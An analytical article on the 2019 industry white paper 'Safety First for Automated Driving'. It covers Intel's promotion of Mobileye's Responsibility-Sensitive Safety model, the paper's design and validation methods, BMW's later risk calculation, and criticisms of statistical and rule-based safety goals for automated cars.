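# Intel, Mobileye and the 2019 white paper "Safety First for Automated Driving"

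## Who wrote the white paper, and what Intel and Mobileye contributed

*Safety First for Automated Driving* (2019), by Wood, Robbel and colleagues, is a white paper on how to design and test self-driving passenger cars. Eleven companies published it on 2 July 2019: the carmakers Audi, BMW, Daimler, FCA US (the American arm of Fiat Chrysler) and Volkswagen, the parts suppliers Aptiv and Continental, the chipmakers Infineon and Intel, the map company HERE and the Chinese internet company Baidu. They started work on it in autumn 2018, according to the slides *Safety for Automated Driving* (2019), hosted by the Bavarian business association vbw. The companies shorten the title to SaFAD.

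"Safety First for Automated Driving" describes itself as a summary of methods that specialists already knew. Earlier publications had each covered one part of the subject, and the group wanted an overview. The paper's overall goal is that automated driving should cause less harm in total than average human driving, even if the machine does slightly worse than a person in some rare situation. It calls this a "positive risk balance". Road tests alone could hardly show this. Wood and colleagues put the average distance between fatal crashes at 228 million kilometres in the United States and 661 million on the German Autobahn, so a test fleet would have to drive a very long way before its crash record was useful evidence.

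The paper covers Levels 3 and 4 of the automation scale used by SAE, an engineering body. At Levels 1 and 2, the car helps a driver who is still in charge, for example by keeping the car in its lane. A Level 3 system does all the driving within set limits, but a person must take over when prompted. At Level 4, nobody has to take over, because the system can bring itself to a safe state. A Level 3 user in a motorway jam needs a licence and must stay alert, while a passenger in a Level 4 city taxi doesn't need a licence or the ability to drive.

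A system's operational design domain is the set of roads, speeds, weather and other conditions in which it is designed to work. This domain can be very narrow. One of the paper's Level 3 examples, the Traffic Jam Pilot, works only up to 60 km/h, on roads with a physical barrier between directions, behind another vehicle, in daylight, without rain and above freezing. It does not change lanes or enter construction sites. A second Level 3 example, the Highway Pilot, goes up to 130 km/h, changes lanes, and works at night and in moderate snow. The Level 4 Car Park Pilot needs no driver, but it moves at no more than 10 km/h and only in certified parking areas. The Level 4 Urban Pilot may reach 70 km/h, but its domain is much narrower without a safety driver.

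The paper also uses the terms "safety by design" and "verification and validation" throughout. Safety by design means planning for safety from the start of the design, for example by giving an electric kettle a switch that cuts the power when the water boils. Later, verification checks that the switch trips at the specified temperature, and validation checks that the kettle is safe in a real kitchen, where somebody will overfill it. In HERE's *How the automotive industry is putting safety first for automated driving*, Michael O'Brien, a co-author from HERE, explained that developers start early because they want to deal with safety concerns before they have gone too far with a design. He also said that automated vehicles should be at least twice as safe as cars with human drivers, a much higher standard than the paper's common goal of being safer than the average driver.

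### Intel's position in 2019

Intel already had its own safety model to promote when it joined the project. In March 2017 it agreed to buy Mobileye, a Jerusalem company that develops computer vision for driver assistance and automated driving, for about $15.3 billion (Intel, 2017). It had completed the tender offer for Mobileye's shares by 8 August (Intel, 2017).

In the same year, Mobileye proposed Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of formal rules for safe driving. The rules define the distance a car must keep from other road users and the "proper response", such as braking, when it is about to come closer than that. Manufacturers can choose their own sensors and planning software.

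A definition of safe driving is of little use to a regulator if only one supplier works with it, so Intel needed other companies to work with it too. Jack Weast, a senior principal engineer at Intel and Mobileye's vice president for automated vehicle standards, was looking for those companies. In the abstract of his 2019 talk *An Open, Transparent, Industry-Driven Approach to AV Safety*, he offered RSS as an open, non-proprietary starting point for the whole industry.

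Eight days before the white paper came out, Weast (2019), in *Developer perspective*, rejected four ways of defining safe driving for a machine. A better statistical record than human drivers is not enough, because miles in an easy place do not equal miles in a hard one. Strict obedience to the traffic rules does not help when other people break them. Weast also rejected "avoid collisions at all costs" and the idea of testing every scenario in simulation, the latter because there is always one more test to run. Weast called ISO 26262, which deals with faults in a car's electronics and software, "essential, but not the full picture", and considered the standard on safety of the intended functionality (whether a system with no fault in it still behaves safely) too open to interpretation. Weast concluded that no industry standard yet defined what it means for an automated vehicle to drive safely,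 and that industry and government should write one together.

This is somewhat at odds with the white paper that Weast was about to put his name to. The paper's overall goal is a statistical comparison with human drivers, and it includes a section on scenario-based testing and relies on both of the ISO standards in the slides. Weast probably meant that such evidence is useful but incomplete, in which case the two positions are compatible. Still, by that reasoning most of the white paper leaves "driving safely" undefined, and Intel proposed RSS as the missing definition.

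### The author list

The white paper lists 46 authors, grouped by company. BMW has eleven and Aptiv eight. FCA US and Volkswagen have five each, Continental four, Audi and Daimler three each, Baidu, HERE and Intel two each, and Infineon one. The four German car brands account for 22 of the names, nearly half. The companies are in alphabetical order, so Aptiv's place at the top and Intel's near the bottom have no significance.

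Intel's two authors are Weast and Alan Tatourian. Mobileye is not among the eleven companies, and the copyright notice lists Intel but not Mobileye. Mobileye's only visible link to the authorship is Weast, who held jobs at both companies but gave an Intel contact address in the paper. A biography in IEEE's *What Are the Roadblocks for Wide-Scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles?* (2021) describes Weast's Mobileye job as leading a global team on safety technology and related standards. IQPC's conference page *Alan Tatourian* lists Tatourian as a security architect in an autonomous driving division.

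The white paper's front matter credits no one with a particular chapter, and Wood and colleagues describe the approach as a consensus of the contributing companies. In the announcements, Weast spoke only of being proud "to have contributed", and HERE called O'Brien "instrumental" in the creation of the paper without specifying O'Brien's part. Weast would be the obvious person to write about RSS, and Tatourian could well have worked on the cybersecurity section, but there is no documentary support for either guess.

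The head count is also weak evidence, since one engineer can draft a whole section while eleven others comment on it. It does suggest that the paper was a joint effort rather than an Intel project with ten other companies in minor roles, which matters for how Intel introduced it to the public.

### Two announcements on one day

The companies agreed on a common press release for 2 July. Intel's copy is titled *Automotive and Mobility Industry Leaders Publish First-of-its-Kind Framework*. In it, the companies describe the paper as a "non-binding organized framework" for developing, testing and validating safe automated vehicles, and as the largest report so far on the subject. They mention the twelve guiding principles on which the paper is based, but not RSS or Mobileye.

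The copies differed slightly. In *Automotive and mobility industry leaders publish first of its kind framework*, BMW's press officer, Ederer, describes the group as "the broadest representation" of the industry, while Intel's copy has "a broad representation". Small edits were evidently possible, but Intel did not add any mention of RSS to its copy.

In a separate announcement the same day, Intel (2019) said that it had published the framework "in collaboration with 10 industry leaders" and that the paper "builds on" RSS, which it presented as its own model for making automated vehicles' decisions safer. Further down, Intel made a narrower claim. It placed RSS under drive planning, the component that works out the car's next manoeuvres, and described it as "highlighted" there. That is quite different from being a model on which the whole paper builds, and Intel did not comment on the change.

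Intel also wrote that the paper reconciles the industry's many approaches into a whole in which "only the best and safest approach is taken". This seems to conflict with the paper's content, since "Safety First for Automated Driving" expressly declines to devise a technical solution because several are possible. Intel counted the publication as part of the "momentum" behind the global acceptance of RSS, along with recent support from Baidu, the French supplier Valeo and the standards body China ITS. Baidu was one of the ten partners, so at least one other company involved in the paper already supported the model. Intel did not say in the announcement whether the other nine did.

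### The paper in Washington

Intel kept using the paper after the launch. In a December 2019 release, *IEEE to Define a Formal Model for Safe Automated Vehicle Decision-Making*, the company reported that the engineering association IEEE had put Weast in charge of a working group for a new standard, and that Intel would contribute RSS as a starting point. A few weeks later, both the working group and the white paper appeared in a submission to Congress.

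A subcommittee of the House Committee on Energy and Commerce held a hearing on automated vehicles on 11 February 2020. The six witnesses listed in the committee's *Hearing on "Autonomous Vehicles"* (2020) came from road safety, the car industry, the trial lawyers' association, the National Federation of the Blind, consumer technology and San Francisco's transport agency. Intel sent no witness, but the hearing record includes a document of about two pages, headed "Safety First", in which Intel "urges Congress" to adopt two policies.

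The document is unsigned, but there is little doubt that Intel wrote it. It presents the company's views throughout and refers to "Intel's Mobileye business unit". In the House Committee on Energy and Commerce's preliminary transcript, *Autonomous Vehicles* (2020), Representative Carter offers letters from Cruise and Intel for the record, and the chairwoman, Jan Schakowsky, later confirms that they are in it. The transcript does not reproduce the letters, so identifying this document as Carter's Intel letter is an inference, though a safe one. Carter introduced the letters as support for the committee's legislative effort, but Intel's text is a little more reserved, listing what the company would like to see in whatever bill Congress might adopt.

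Intel first asked for "safety assurance" in automated vehicles' decisions. It said manufacturers should keep certifying their own vehicles, as US law already provides, and one federal framework should apply to everyone. It also wanted future test procedures to let an observer check, before and after a vehicle goes on sale, that the vehicle follows a "repeatable and deterministic (vs. probabilistic) safety model". RSS fits that description closely, and Intel went on to recommend it by name.

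The second request concerned exemptions. Federal safety standards assume a human driver, so a vehicle without a steering wheel or pedals cannot meet some of them. The regulator could exempt 2,500 vehicles a year, and the committee was discussing a draft that would have raised this in steps to 100,000 for each manufacturer. Intel wanted Congress to consider ride-hailing fleets before privately owned cars, arguing that a fleet is easier to control and would help build public trust.

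Intel cited the white paper to Congress as evidence for its first request. It said that it had joined ten other industry leaders in publishing the framework, and that the framework features RSS as "an element" of a vehicle that is safe by design. In the white paper, "element" is a technical term for a component such as sensor fusion or drive planning, and RSS is not on the paper's list of elements. Intel had been more careful in July, when it placed RSS *under* an element. The footnote gives the title and web address of Intel's own announcement, but its page numbers, 55 and 56, refer to the white paper, where the section on drive planning begins on page 55. Anyone who followed the link would have reached Intel's account of the paper first.

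The white paper has another weakness as support for this request. Intel was asking Congress for a deterministic model rather than a probabilistic one, but the eleven companies shared a probabilistic goal, which was to achieve a better balance of risk than the average driver. A vehicle could be designed for both, but Intel's partners had not endorsed its preference for a deterministic model.

The companies were careful to endorse very little. Wood and colleagues state in the abstract that the paper is not meant as a final statement, or as a minimum or maximum guideline or standard. They call it incomplete and expect revisions as technology, law and public acceptance change. They leave out misuse, data privacy and unsupervised machine learning, among other topics. The companies supply the text "as is", without warranty, and each one "specifically reserves its right" to use whatever standards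 or processes suit its own needs. If any sentence in the paper seems to conflict with this, the non-binding reading prevails.

Some of the participants described the paper in firmer terms. In their September 2019 slides, *Safety First for Automated Driving*, Lanyi and Syguda (2019) called the content "a minimum basis shared commonly by the partner consortium". Sandro Syguda was one of Continental's four authors on the white paper. The phrase appeared under an antitrust heading, and the slides added that a real product always needs further measures, so they probably meant the minimum the partners could agree on, not the minimum a car must meet. O'Brien told HERE that the companies had come together "to agree on basic standards", but left the standards "against which we can be held to account" to a second version. A partner such as BMW or Daimler could therefore sign a paper that discussed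 RSS in July 2019 and still build a car without it.

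## How the paper turns twelve principles into a vehicle design

The eleven companies agreed on a way to get from a general safety goal to a list of vehicle parts, and then to test the result. The goal, a positive risk balance, came from the ethics commission on automated driving that the German transport minister had appointed. Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety*, quote the commission's 2017 rule that licensing an automated driving system is unjustifiable unless it promises "at least a diminution in harm compared with human driving".

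Under this goal, Wood and colleagues set twelve principles. Four concern the driving system. It must cope when its parts fail (safe operation), recognise its limits and reduce the risk when it reaches them (safety layer), handle the situations typical of the conditions it is designed for (operational design domain), and drive lawfully and predictably (behaviour in traffic). Four concern the person in the car. Users must be fit to take over and know which tasks remain theirs (user responsibility). Takeover requests must be clear, and the car must reduce the risk by itself if the user does not respond (vehicle-initiated handover). Switching the system on or off must require a deliberate act (operator-initiated handover), and developers must allow for the effects of automation on the driver, including just after it switches off (interdependency). The last four are security, data recording, passive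 safety (protecting people in a crash, including in new seating positions) and safety assessment.

The principles come from six public sources: a United Nations working group, British insurers, US accident investigators, a US survey of crash causes, the German ethics commission and the German Road Traffic Act. Wood and colleagues cite all six together, so a reader cannot tell which principle came from which source. In their conclusion they describe the principles as derived from the positive risk balance, but the chapter presents a collection of existing recommendations. The list is sensible, but its connection to the goal of a positive risk balance is looser than any other step in the paper's reasoning.

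### From principles to parts

The paper next sorts dangers by cause. A working camera that misses a pedestrian in fog falls under safety of the intended functionality, a broken camera under functional safety, and a hacked camera under cybersecurity. The 2019 document on intended functionality covered only Levels 1 and 2, so the companies had to extend it to Levels 3 and 4. The cybersecurity standard was still a draft.

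These three domains can conflict. A car is safer if it slows down or stops when it detects a fault, but an attacker may want to trigger that reaction. Encryption takes computing time, and a braking command cannot be delayed for long. Other measures help in more than one domain. When a camera, a radar and a laser scanner all cover the road, one bad sensor matters less, and an attacker has to fool three different devices at once.

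Functional safety also needed rethinking. Engineers have traditionally built driver-assistance parts to switch off when they fail, because the driver can take over. A Level 3 driver may be looking elsewhere, so steering and braking have to keep working for a while after a failure. Wood and colleagues therefore divide the vehicle's required capabilities into seven "fail-safe" and six "fail-degraded" ones. The system can stop providing a fail-safe capability after a failure, as long as the fail-degraded ones cover the loss. It must keep providing the fail-degraded capabilities, at some reduced level, until it is safe to switch off.

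| Fail-safe capabilities | Fail-degraded capabilities |
|---|---|
| FS_1: determine location | FD_1: keep the vehicle controllable for its operator |
| FS_2: perceive relevant objects nearby | FD_2: detect when the degraded mode is unavailable |
| FS_3: predict what those objects will do | FD_3: change modes safely and keep the user aware of the mode |
| FS_4: create a collision-free and lawful driving plan | FD_4: react to poor performance and failures by degrading |
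| FS_5: carry out the plan | FD_5: reduce performance when something fails in degraded mode |
| FS_6: communicate with other road users | FD_6: drive in degraded mode within tighter limits |
| FS_7: detect when normal performance is not achieved | |

Wood and colleagues then describe twenty elements that provide the capabilities, from sensors and sensor fusion (which merges the sensors' data into one picture) to drive planning, steering, power supply and the driver's display. They connect these in a generic architecture that follows the usual robotics order of sense, plan, act. Monitors watch the elements for failures and poor performance and report to a "mode manager", which switches between manual, automated and degraded driving. The architecture duplicates some elements so that at least degraded driving remains possible if any one is lost. The duplicates should differ in design, since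 two identical units can fail for the same reason.

A table in the paper matches capabilities to principles, and a diagram matches elements to capabilities. Engineers can use them to find a principle that no capability serves or a part that serves no purpose. When somebody changes a line of code, developers can also look up which capabilities the change affects and test those again. In the table, safe mode changes (FD_3) serve eight of the twelve principles and controllability (FD_1) serves seven, while perceiving objects serves only three. By this count, more principles depend on the handover between car and person than on any other part of the design.

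A cross in a table doesn't specify how well a camera must see, though, and Wood and colleagues call the capabilities necessary but not sufficient. The method also requires a system that can be divided into elements. The paper's appendix on neural networks recommends using a network as one component, for instance to detect objects. It leaves out networks that turn raw sensor data directly into steering and braking commands. Such a network would have no separate perception or planning element to trace.

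### The Highway Pilot when a sensor degrades

The Level 3 Highway Pilot shows how the parts work together. It has three minimal risk conditions, meaning states of tolerable risk: the driver has taken over, the car is keeping its lane at no more than 80 km/h, or it has stopped in its lane. The usual definition of a minimal risk condition covers only a standstill, but Wood and colleagues widened it to include the other two.

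Suppose the car is doing 120 km/h when dirt covers part of its front sensor set, so that it no longer perceives distant objects properly (FS_2).

1. A monitor detects that performance has dropped below the specified level and reports it to the mode manager (FS_7). Another monitor has been checking all along that the degraded mode is available (FD_2). If it isn't, the driver has to take over.
2. The mode manager chooses the reaction (FD_4). For reduced visibility the paper's example is to slow to 80 km/h and stay in lane, without a takeover request.
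3. Drive planning works out a new path that allows for the shorter sensor range (FD_5). The brakes and steering carry it out (FD_6), and the display tells the driver about the change of mode (FD_3).
4. If the sensor becomes clean again and all capabilities return, the car can go back to normal operation.
5. If the car is instead about to leave its operational design domain, for example because moderate rain has turned heavy, the mode manager requests a takeover. The car has been monitoring whether the driver is in the seat with open eyes (FD_1), and it hands over control only once the driver is back in charge (FD_3).
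6. If the driver does not respond, the car brakes to a stop in its lane (FD_6).

The Highway Pilot needs duplicate equipment to support its slow-driving state, including a second sensor set, a second drive planner and a second mode manager. The simpler Traffic Jam Pilot has no such state, so it either hands control to the driver or stops.

As a last step, stopping in a motorway lane is safer than driving blind, but other drivers may still run into the car. Koopman and Widen argue that the risk analysis of an in-lane stop should include what may happen after the car has stopped. Wood and colleagues concede that a car stopping on its last valid path might leave its lane, but call this very unlikely. They want degraded driving to be as rare as possible but set no limit on how often it may occur.

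### Why a good design still needs testing

Engineers can only design for dangers they have thought of, so Wood and colleagues call safety by design fundamental but insufficient. They give the example that nobody can foresee every combination of sun angle, pedestrians' clothing and objects that hide them. Some of these combinations will be both unknown and unsafe. Verification covers the known scenarios, and validation has to supply statistical evidence about the rest.

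German motorways see an average of one fatal crash per 661 million km driven, and a test fleet would have to drive much further than that to show that an automated system is no worse. If fatal crashes happen at random at a rate of λ per kilometre, the chance of seeing none in n kilometres is e^(−λn). To show with 95% confidence that the system is no worse than human drivers, this chance must be 5% or less at the human rate, which requires λn to be about 3 (the "rule of three"). The fleet would therefore have to drive 3 × 661 million km, or about 2 billion km, without a fatal crash. A hundred cars driving day and night at 100 km/h would need more than 22 years. An important software change could then invalidate the result, since a valid statistical claim requires a stable system.

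For the Highway Pilot, Wood and colleagues suggest "several million kilometers" of real driving, reasoning that a Level 3 system needs at least as much as a current Level 2 system. Over five million kilometers, for example, a system as safe as the average motorway driver would have a 99% chance of avoiding a fatal crash, but a system a hundred times as dangerous would still have a chance of about 47%. The test drive is therefore almost useless as evidence about deaths, though it has other uses, such as finding sensor errors and collecting scenarios.

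The paper's way around this burden is to combine several weaker kinds of evidence:

- **Scenario classes.** Engineers group similar situations, such as cars cutting in at similar speeds and distances, and run a few tests in each group. This saves a lot of driving if the situations in a group really are alike.
- **Simulation.** Software can run dangerous situations in huge numbers, but only as accurately as its models allow. Heavy fog is a hard case: a test track cannot reproduce it, and simulated fog depends on imperfect models of the sensors.
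- **Tests of single elements.** Developers can test sensor fusion against recorded drives, or drive planning against simulated traffic, without waiting for the whole car to crash.
- **Early warning signs.** Broken traffic rules and other near misses are far more common than deaths, so they yield statistics sooner.
- **Field monitoring.** After the launch, companies watch for scenarios they had missed. New software can run in the background on real sensor data, with no control over the car. In the paper's example of a four-level risk scale, the top level means that the company disables the function immediately.

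The takeover tests also have a sample-size problem. Wood and colleagues cite a European code of practice that requires 20 out of 20 test subjects to react adequately in a scenario, which gives "a basic indication of validity". By the same arithmetic as above, a perfect score from 20 people is still compatible with a failure rate of almost 14%. A test of this size is good enough for finding a confusing display, but it is weak support for relying on the driver as the fallback on a motorway.

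"Safety First for Automated Driving" does not explain how to combine this evidence. It lists the factors that should determine the amount of testing, including the confidence level and the proof that redundant sensors are independent, and leaves the details to a later publication. Wood and colleagues also cautioned that it was still hard to argue statistical safety directly from simulation results.

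### BMW's later calculation

BMW later used a method that does add up the evidence. *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller and colleagues, 2025) describes how BMW developed, released and obtained approval for its first Level 3 system, Personal Pilot L3. The system drives in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h, so it is closer to the white paper's Traffic Jam Pilot than to its Highway Pilot.

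Werling and colleagues call the 2-billion-kilometre type of problem the "approval trap": a company builds the car first, treats it as a black box, and then needs a huge fleet and many years to measure its failure rate. They avoid this by measuring the parts and calculating the whole. In their example a car has three sensors and brakes for a pedestrian if at least two detect one. In 1,000 encounters the sensors miss the pedestrian zero, one and two times. Allowing for the small sample, the estimated miss rates are p₁ = 1/1002, p₂ = 2/1002 and p₃ = 3/1002. The car fails to brake when two or more sensors miss, so its failure probability is

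p₁p₂ + p₁p₃ + p₂p₃ − 2p₁p₂p₃ ≈ 0.000011,

or about one in 90,000. Testing the complete car as a black box would take around 100,000 successful stops to reach the same estimate, a hundred times as much data.

The saving depends on the sensors failing independently. If low sun and spray blinded two sensors together in one encounter out of 10,000, the true failure rate would be about ten times the calculated one, and a sample of 1,000 encounters would have a 90% chance of containing no such case. Werling and colleagues state this assumption and justify it for a first analysis on the grounds that cameras, radar and laser scanners work on different physical principles. Their framework also includes a separate analysis of dependent performance. They warn that they gave up some realism in their examples, particularly in the numbers, so the example demonstrates the method but gives no evidence of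 how safe BMW's car is.

The full framework applies the same idea to the whole vehicle. Engineers list hazardous scenarios, measure how uncertain the system and its surroundings are in each, and run a simulation that draws random values from those uncertainties to estimate the remaining risk. They then evaluate that estimate with a sensitivity analysis. The white paper already contained most of these elements, but simulation now produces the risk estimate.

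Werling and colleagues also avoid the white paper's terms "functional safety" and "safety of the intended functionality" because they find the car industry's use of them misleading from Level 3 upwards. In their view, ISO 26262 requires engineers to fix every error they find, which is impossible for a perception system, while ISO 21448, the standard on intended functionality, is vague about how to divide a vehicle's risk target among its components. One of the white paper's publishers had thus come to see two of the paper's three domains as an awkward division of a single problem.

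### Who bears the remaining risk

Koopman and Widen, an engineer and a law professor, consider a positive risk balance a necessary but insufficient goal. One problem is that the average for human drivers includes older cars and driving at night, in snow and while drunk, so a new automated car in good weather may look safer without driving better. In Pennsylvania, the death rate per mile varies by a factor of about five with the type of road alone. Estimates of the national average also differ. Koopman and Widen use one death per 74 million miles (119 million km) for the United States, while the white paper uses one fatal crash per 228 million km, about twice the distance. Too few crashes kill more than one person to explain that gap.

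A second problem is what they call a risk subsidy. If a new car has automatic emergency braking and most older cars don't, the braking may save enough lives to hide that the automated driver is worse than a person driving the same car.

Their most serious objection is that total harm can fall while the risk moves to people who are less able to protect themselves. They cite researcher Noah Goodall's example of a vehicle that kills 1,000 fewer car occupants but 100 more pedestrians. Many people would reject that vehicle even though it saves 900 lives on balance. "Safety First for Automated Driving" could allow such a shift, because it accepts slightly worse results in rare situations and does not require anyone to check whether those situations repeatedly involve the same group of people.

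The best reply is that delaying deployment also causes deaths. Koopman and Widen report the argument of Kalra and Groves, two RAND Corporation researchers, that companies should deploy automated cars as soon as they reduce net harm, even by 10%, rather than wait until they are nearly perfect. In Goodall's case, a regulator who bans the vehicle protects 100 pedestrians but sacrifices 1,000 occupants, who are also real people even though nobody will ever be able to name them.

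This reply is strong when the only choice is between the flawed vehicle and no vehicle, but often the maker can fix the pattern. If a car keeps hitting road workers, its maker can retrain the perception system or keep the car out of construction sites, and still preserve most of the benefit. With little extra work, a developer could report the balance for each group of road users as well as the total, though reliable figures for small groups would take longer to collect. This matters less for the Highway Pilot, which encounters few pedestrians, than for the Urban Pilot, but the Highway Pilot does drive through construction sites.

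The white paper also sets requirements that don't depend on totals. Its principle on behaviour in traffic requires the car to be predictable and manageable for vulnerable road users, and its drive-planning element must keep a safe distance in every encounter, whoever the other person is.

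## How much of RSS the white paper contains

The white paper repeats most of what RSS requires of a car around other road users, but it leaves out the equations and never names RSS or Mobileye.

### How RSS works

Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, started from the duty of care, the legal principle that people must take reasonable care when their actions could harm others. The three Mobileye researchers wanted a version precise enough for a computer to follow. They couldn't promise that the car would never be in a crash, because a car surrounded by others on a motorway has no way to stop one of them from swerving into it. Their aim was a car that never causes a crash and can make up for other drivers' reasonable mistakes. They formalised five common-sense rules:

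1. Do not run into the car ahead.
2. Do not cut in recklessly.
3. Treat right of way as something others give you, not something you take.
4. Take care where you cannot see far.
5. Avoid a crash if you can do so without causing another one.

Under rule 3, for example, a car with a green light must still brake for a car stuck in the junction, provided it has enough room to stop.

For rule 1, the researchers calculated how much room a following car needs. In their worst case, the front car suddenly brakes hard, while the rear car speeds up until it reacts and then brakes only moderately. The minimum safe distance is

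d = v₁ρ + ½aρ² + (v₁ + aρ)² / 2b − v₂² / 2B

or zero if the result is negative. The symbols are:

- v₁ and v₂: the speeds of the rear car and the front car
- ρ: the rear car's response time
- a: the rear car's maximum acceleration during that time
- b: the minimum braking the rear car then applies
- B: the maximum braking it expects from the front car

The first two terms are the distance the rear car covers before it reacts, and the third is its braking distance. The last term is the front car's braking distance, which reduces the gap needed.

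If both cars are doing 20 m/s (72 km/h), with ρ = 1 s, a = 2, b = 4 and B = 8 m/s², the rear car covers 21 m before it reacts. It is then doing 22 m/s and needs another 60.5 m to stop. The front car stops in 25 m, so the safe distance is 21 + 60.5 − 25 = 56.5 m.

If the designers assume that the front car brakes at no more than 6 m/s², the distance falls to about 48 m. A gap eight metres shorter is useful in dense traffic, but the assumption may be wrong. If the front car brakes at 8 m/s² and the rear car does only the minimum that RSS requires, the rear car hits the stationary front car at about 29 km/h.

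RSS also has a formula for the sideways gap. A situation is dangerous only when both gaps are too short. Cars side by side in neighbouring lanes have no lengthways gap, but they are safe as long as the sideways gap is wide enough. The danger threshold is the moment when the situation becomes dangerous, and the proper response depends on which gap became too short last. If it was the lengthways gap, the rear car must brake at b or harder once its response time is over. If it was the sideways gap, the cars must stop moving towards each other.

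Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that a car that always responds properly never hits the car in front. Each dangerous episode begins at a safe distance, which by definition leaves enough room to stop, so the episode ends without a crash and the same reasoning applies to the next one. If everyone followed the rules, there would be no collisions. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) confirmed the longitudinal part of the model with KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for systems that move continuously. The result holds only as long as the front car never brakes harder than B.

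### What the white paper repeats

The white paper overlaps with RSS mainly in capability FS_4, which is to create a collision-free and lawful driving plan, and in the section on the drive-planning element.

| Idea | RSS | White paper |
|---|---|---|
| Safe distance | Formulas for both gaps | Keep both gaps safe; no formula |
| Right of way | Given, not taken | The same phrase |
| Hidden road users | Take care where visibility is limited | Be prepared for someone to appear suddenly |
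| Evasion | Required if it causes no other crash | Recommended; may take priority over traffic rules |
| Dangerous situation | Both gaps too short | A collision is possible, e.g. one gap is too short |
| Danger threshold | First dangerous moment | Moment just before the danger |
| Proper response | Specific limits on acceleration and braking | Whatever reaction restores a safe state |
| Parameters | Regulators should set them | Advance agreement would help; no values |

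The terms "danger threshold" and "proper response" are too distinctive to have been coined independently, so the text clearly comes from RSS. Wood and colleagues also repeat RSS's central promise, that a car which responds properly should not cause collisions and should often avoid those that others cause. They have no separate rule against cutting in, but the safe sideways distance addresses many of the same situations.

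The section on predicting other road users contains another idea from RSS. Wood and colleagues want the system to plan for "worst-case reasonable behavior", which is less extreme than the worst that is physically possible. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues explain that a limit is necessary because, if B were infinite, a car would have to treat every vehicle ahead as if it were standing still. In the example above, the gap would grow to 81.5 m. The white paper adds that assumptions about reasonable behavior should suit local "driving cultures".

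The white paper loses some of RSS's precision. Under its definition, a situation can be dangerous because the lengthways *or* the sideways distance is too short. Read literally, this means a car is in danger whenever it drives alongside another, even in a separate lane with plenty of room. The phrase is only an example within the definition, so it is probably loose drafting, but an engineer could not program it as written.

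### What the white paper leaves out

Wood and colleagues cite the 2017 RSS paper once, as "a theoretical approach", in a drive-planning section of less than two pages in a white paper of nearly 150. They adopt no formula or parameter value. They say developers must still apply rules like those in RSS to real mixed traffic and evaluate the effects.

In the same sentence, *Safety First for Automated Driving* cites a second example, the "rulebooks" of Censi, Slutsky and colleagues (2019), from *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks*. A rulebook is a set of rules in order of priority, each with a measure of how badly a possible outcome would violate it. Suppose a broken-down lorry blocks the lane and the only way past is across a solid line. RSS can determine whether the gap to oncoming traffic is safe. A rulebook can rank keeping clear of other people above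 staying behind the line, and the planner then picks the outcome that does best under that order. The two approaches are compatible, since keeping a safe distance could be a rule in a rulebook.

Censi and colleagues used rulebooks on the cars of nuTonomy, which Aptiv owned. So two of the eleven companies had their own model in the same sentence. The white paper's remarks on formal rules mention both "parameters", the main ingredient of RSS, and "hierarchies", the main ingredient of rulebooks. The idea that a car may put avoiding a crash above a traffic rule is also closer to a rulebook than to RSS.

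Other passages are more favourable to Intel. Wood and colleagues present their rules as examples, but add that developers should follow them in all drive modes. Their section on traffic rules discusses a Californian law against driving faster than is safe for the conditions, which a computer cannot apply without a definition of "safe". They suggest supplying parameters for "a formal safety model such as the one in the Drive Planning element". The words "the one" are odd after two examples, but a model that needs parameters sounds much more like RSS.

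Weast's *An Open, Transparent, technology neutral Industry-driven Approach to Safety* presented RSS as a "checker". An AI-based planner proposes an action, and RSS checks whether it is safe and determines the proper response if it isn't. The white paper's appendix on neural networks recommends this doer/checker design as one option, but cites Koopman and Wagner for it and doesn't link it to RSS. A company could therefore follow that advice with a different checker.

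### Statistics or rules

The white paper's goal of a positive risk balance is statistical, and Mobileye developed RSS largely because it distrusted statistical proof. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues put the human rate at one fatal crash per million hours of driving and argued that society would expect machines to be a thousand times safer. Testing whether a system met that standard would take about a billion hours, or 30 billion miles at 30 mph. Even then, by the same arithmetic as for the Highway Pilot's test drive, a system that narrowly missed the target would have about a 37% chance of finishing without a fatal crash.

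In the June 2019 slides, Weast applied the same criticism to disengagements, the occasions when a safety driver has to take over. A company can reduce their number by keeping its cars away from difficult streets. According to Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues, a simulator may predict one planner's crash rate very well, but the next version of the planner may behave oddly and confuse human drivers, whose reactions nobody has modelled.

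The eleven companies accepted much of this, including that road tests alone cannot prove safety. The main disagreement is over whether to count crashes for which the car is not responsible. When a pedestrian is waiting at a red light and a car approaches on green, RSS lets the car drive on at normal speed, on the assumption that the pedestrian will stay on the pavement. If the pedestrian steps out too late for the car to stop and is killed, the car is not responsible under RSS. A risk balance counts that death like any other, and Wood and colleagues expressly want planners to allow for people who cross on red in cities. A car could therefore obey RSS and still miss the white paper's goal. A car with an excellent crash record could also violate RSS by sometimes following too closely.

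A developer can still combine the two, and probably should. RSS would constrain every driving decision, and statistics would be used to test the assumptions behind RSS, such as whether the sensors detect the car ahead and how often other drivers brake harder than B. Mobileye itself relies on statistics for sensing. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues say that about 100,000 hours of recorded driving are enough to validate it, because redundant systems detect the same objects. If two systems each fail once in about 30,000 hours, they would fail together roughly once in a billion hours, provided their failures are independent. BMW's later calculation needed the same assumption.

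A developer could also use violations of the RSS distance as one of the white paper's early warning signs. But Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues doubt that near misses predict crashes in rare, difficult cases, so the developer would still have to count actual harm after launch.

### Objections to RSS

The companies did not explain why they adopted none of the formulas, but there were reasons to hesitate, and researchers were still raising them in 2025 and 2026. Mobileye's answers here date from 2017 and 2019, so they anticipate these later criticisms.

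*A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems* (2025) points out that if the sensors miss the vehicle ahead, nobody can guarantee that the car will obey even rule 1, which is to keep a safe distance. Mobileye responds that RSS deals with decisions, and that sensing needs its own validation and at least two independent ways of detecting each object. That division is fair, but it leaves a large part of the risk outside the proof. *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety* (2025), which does not deal with RSS, gives some idea of how large. In its model, a car that overlooks only 0.01% of hazards still has a non-negligible chance of an accident in a year of non-stop driving.

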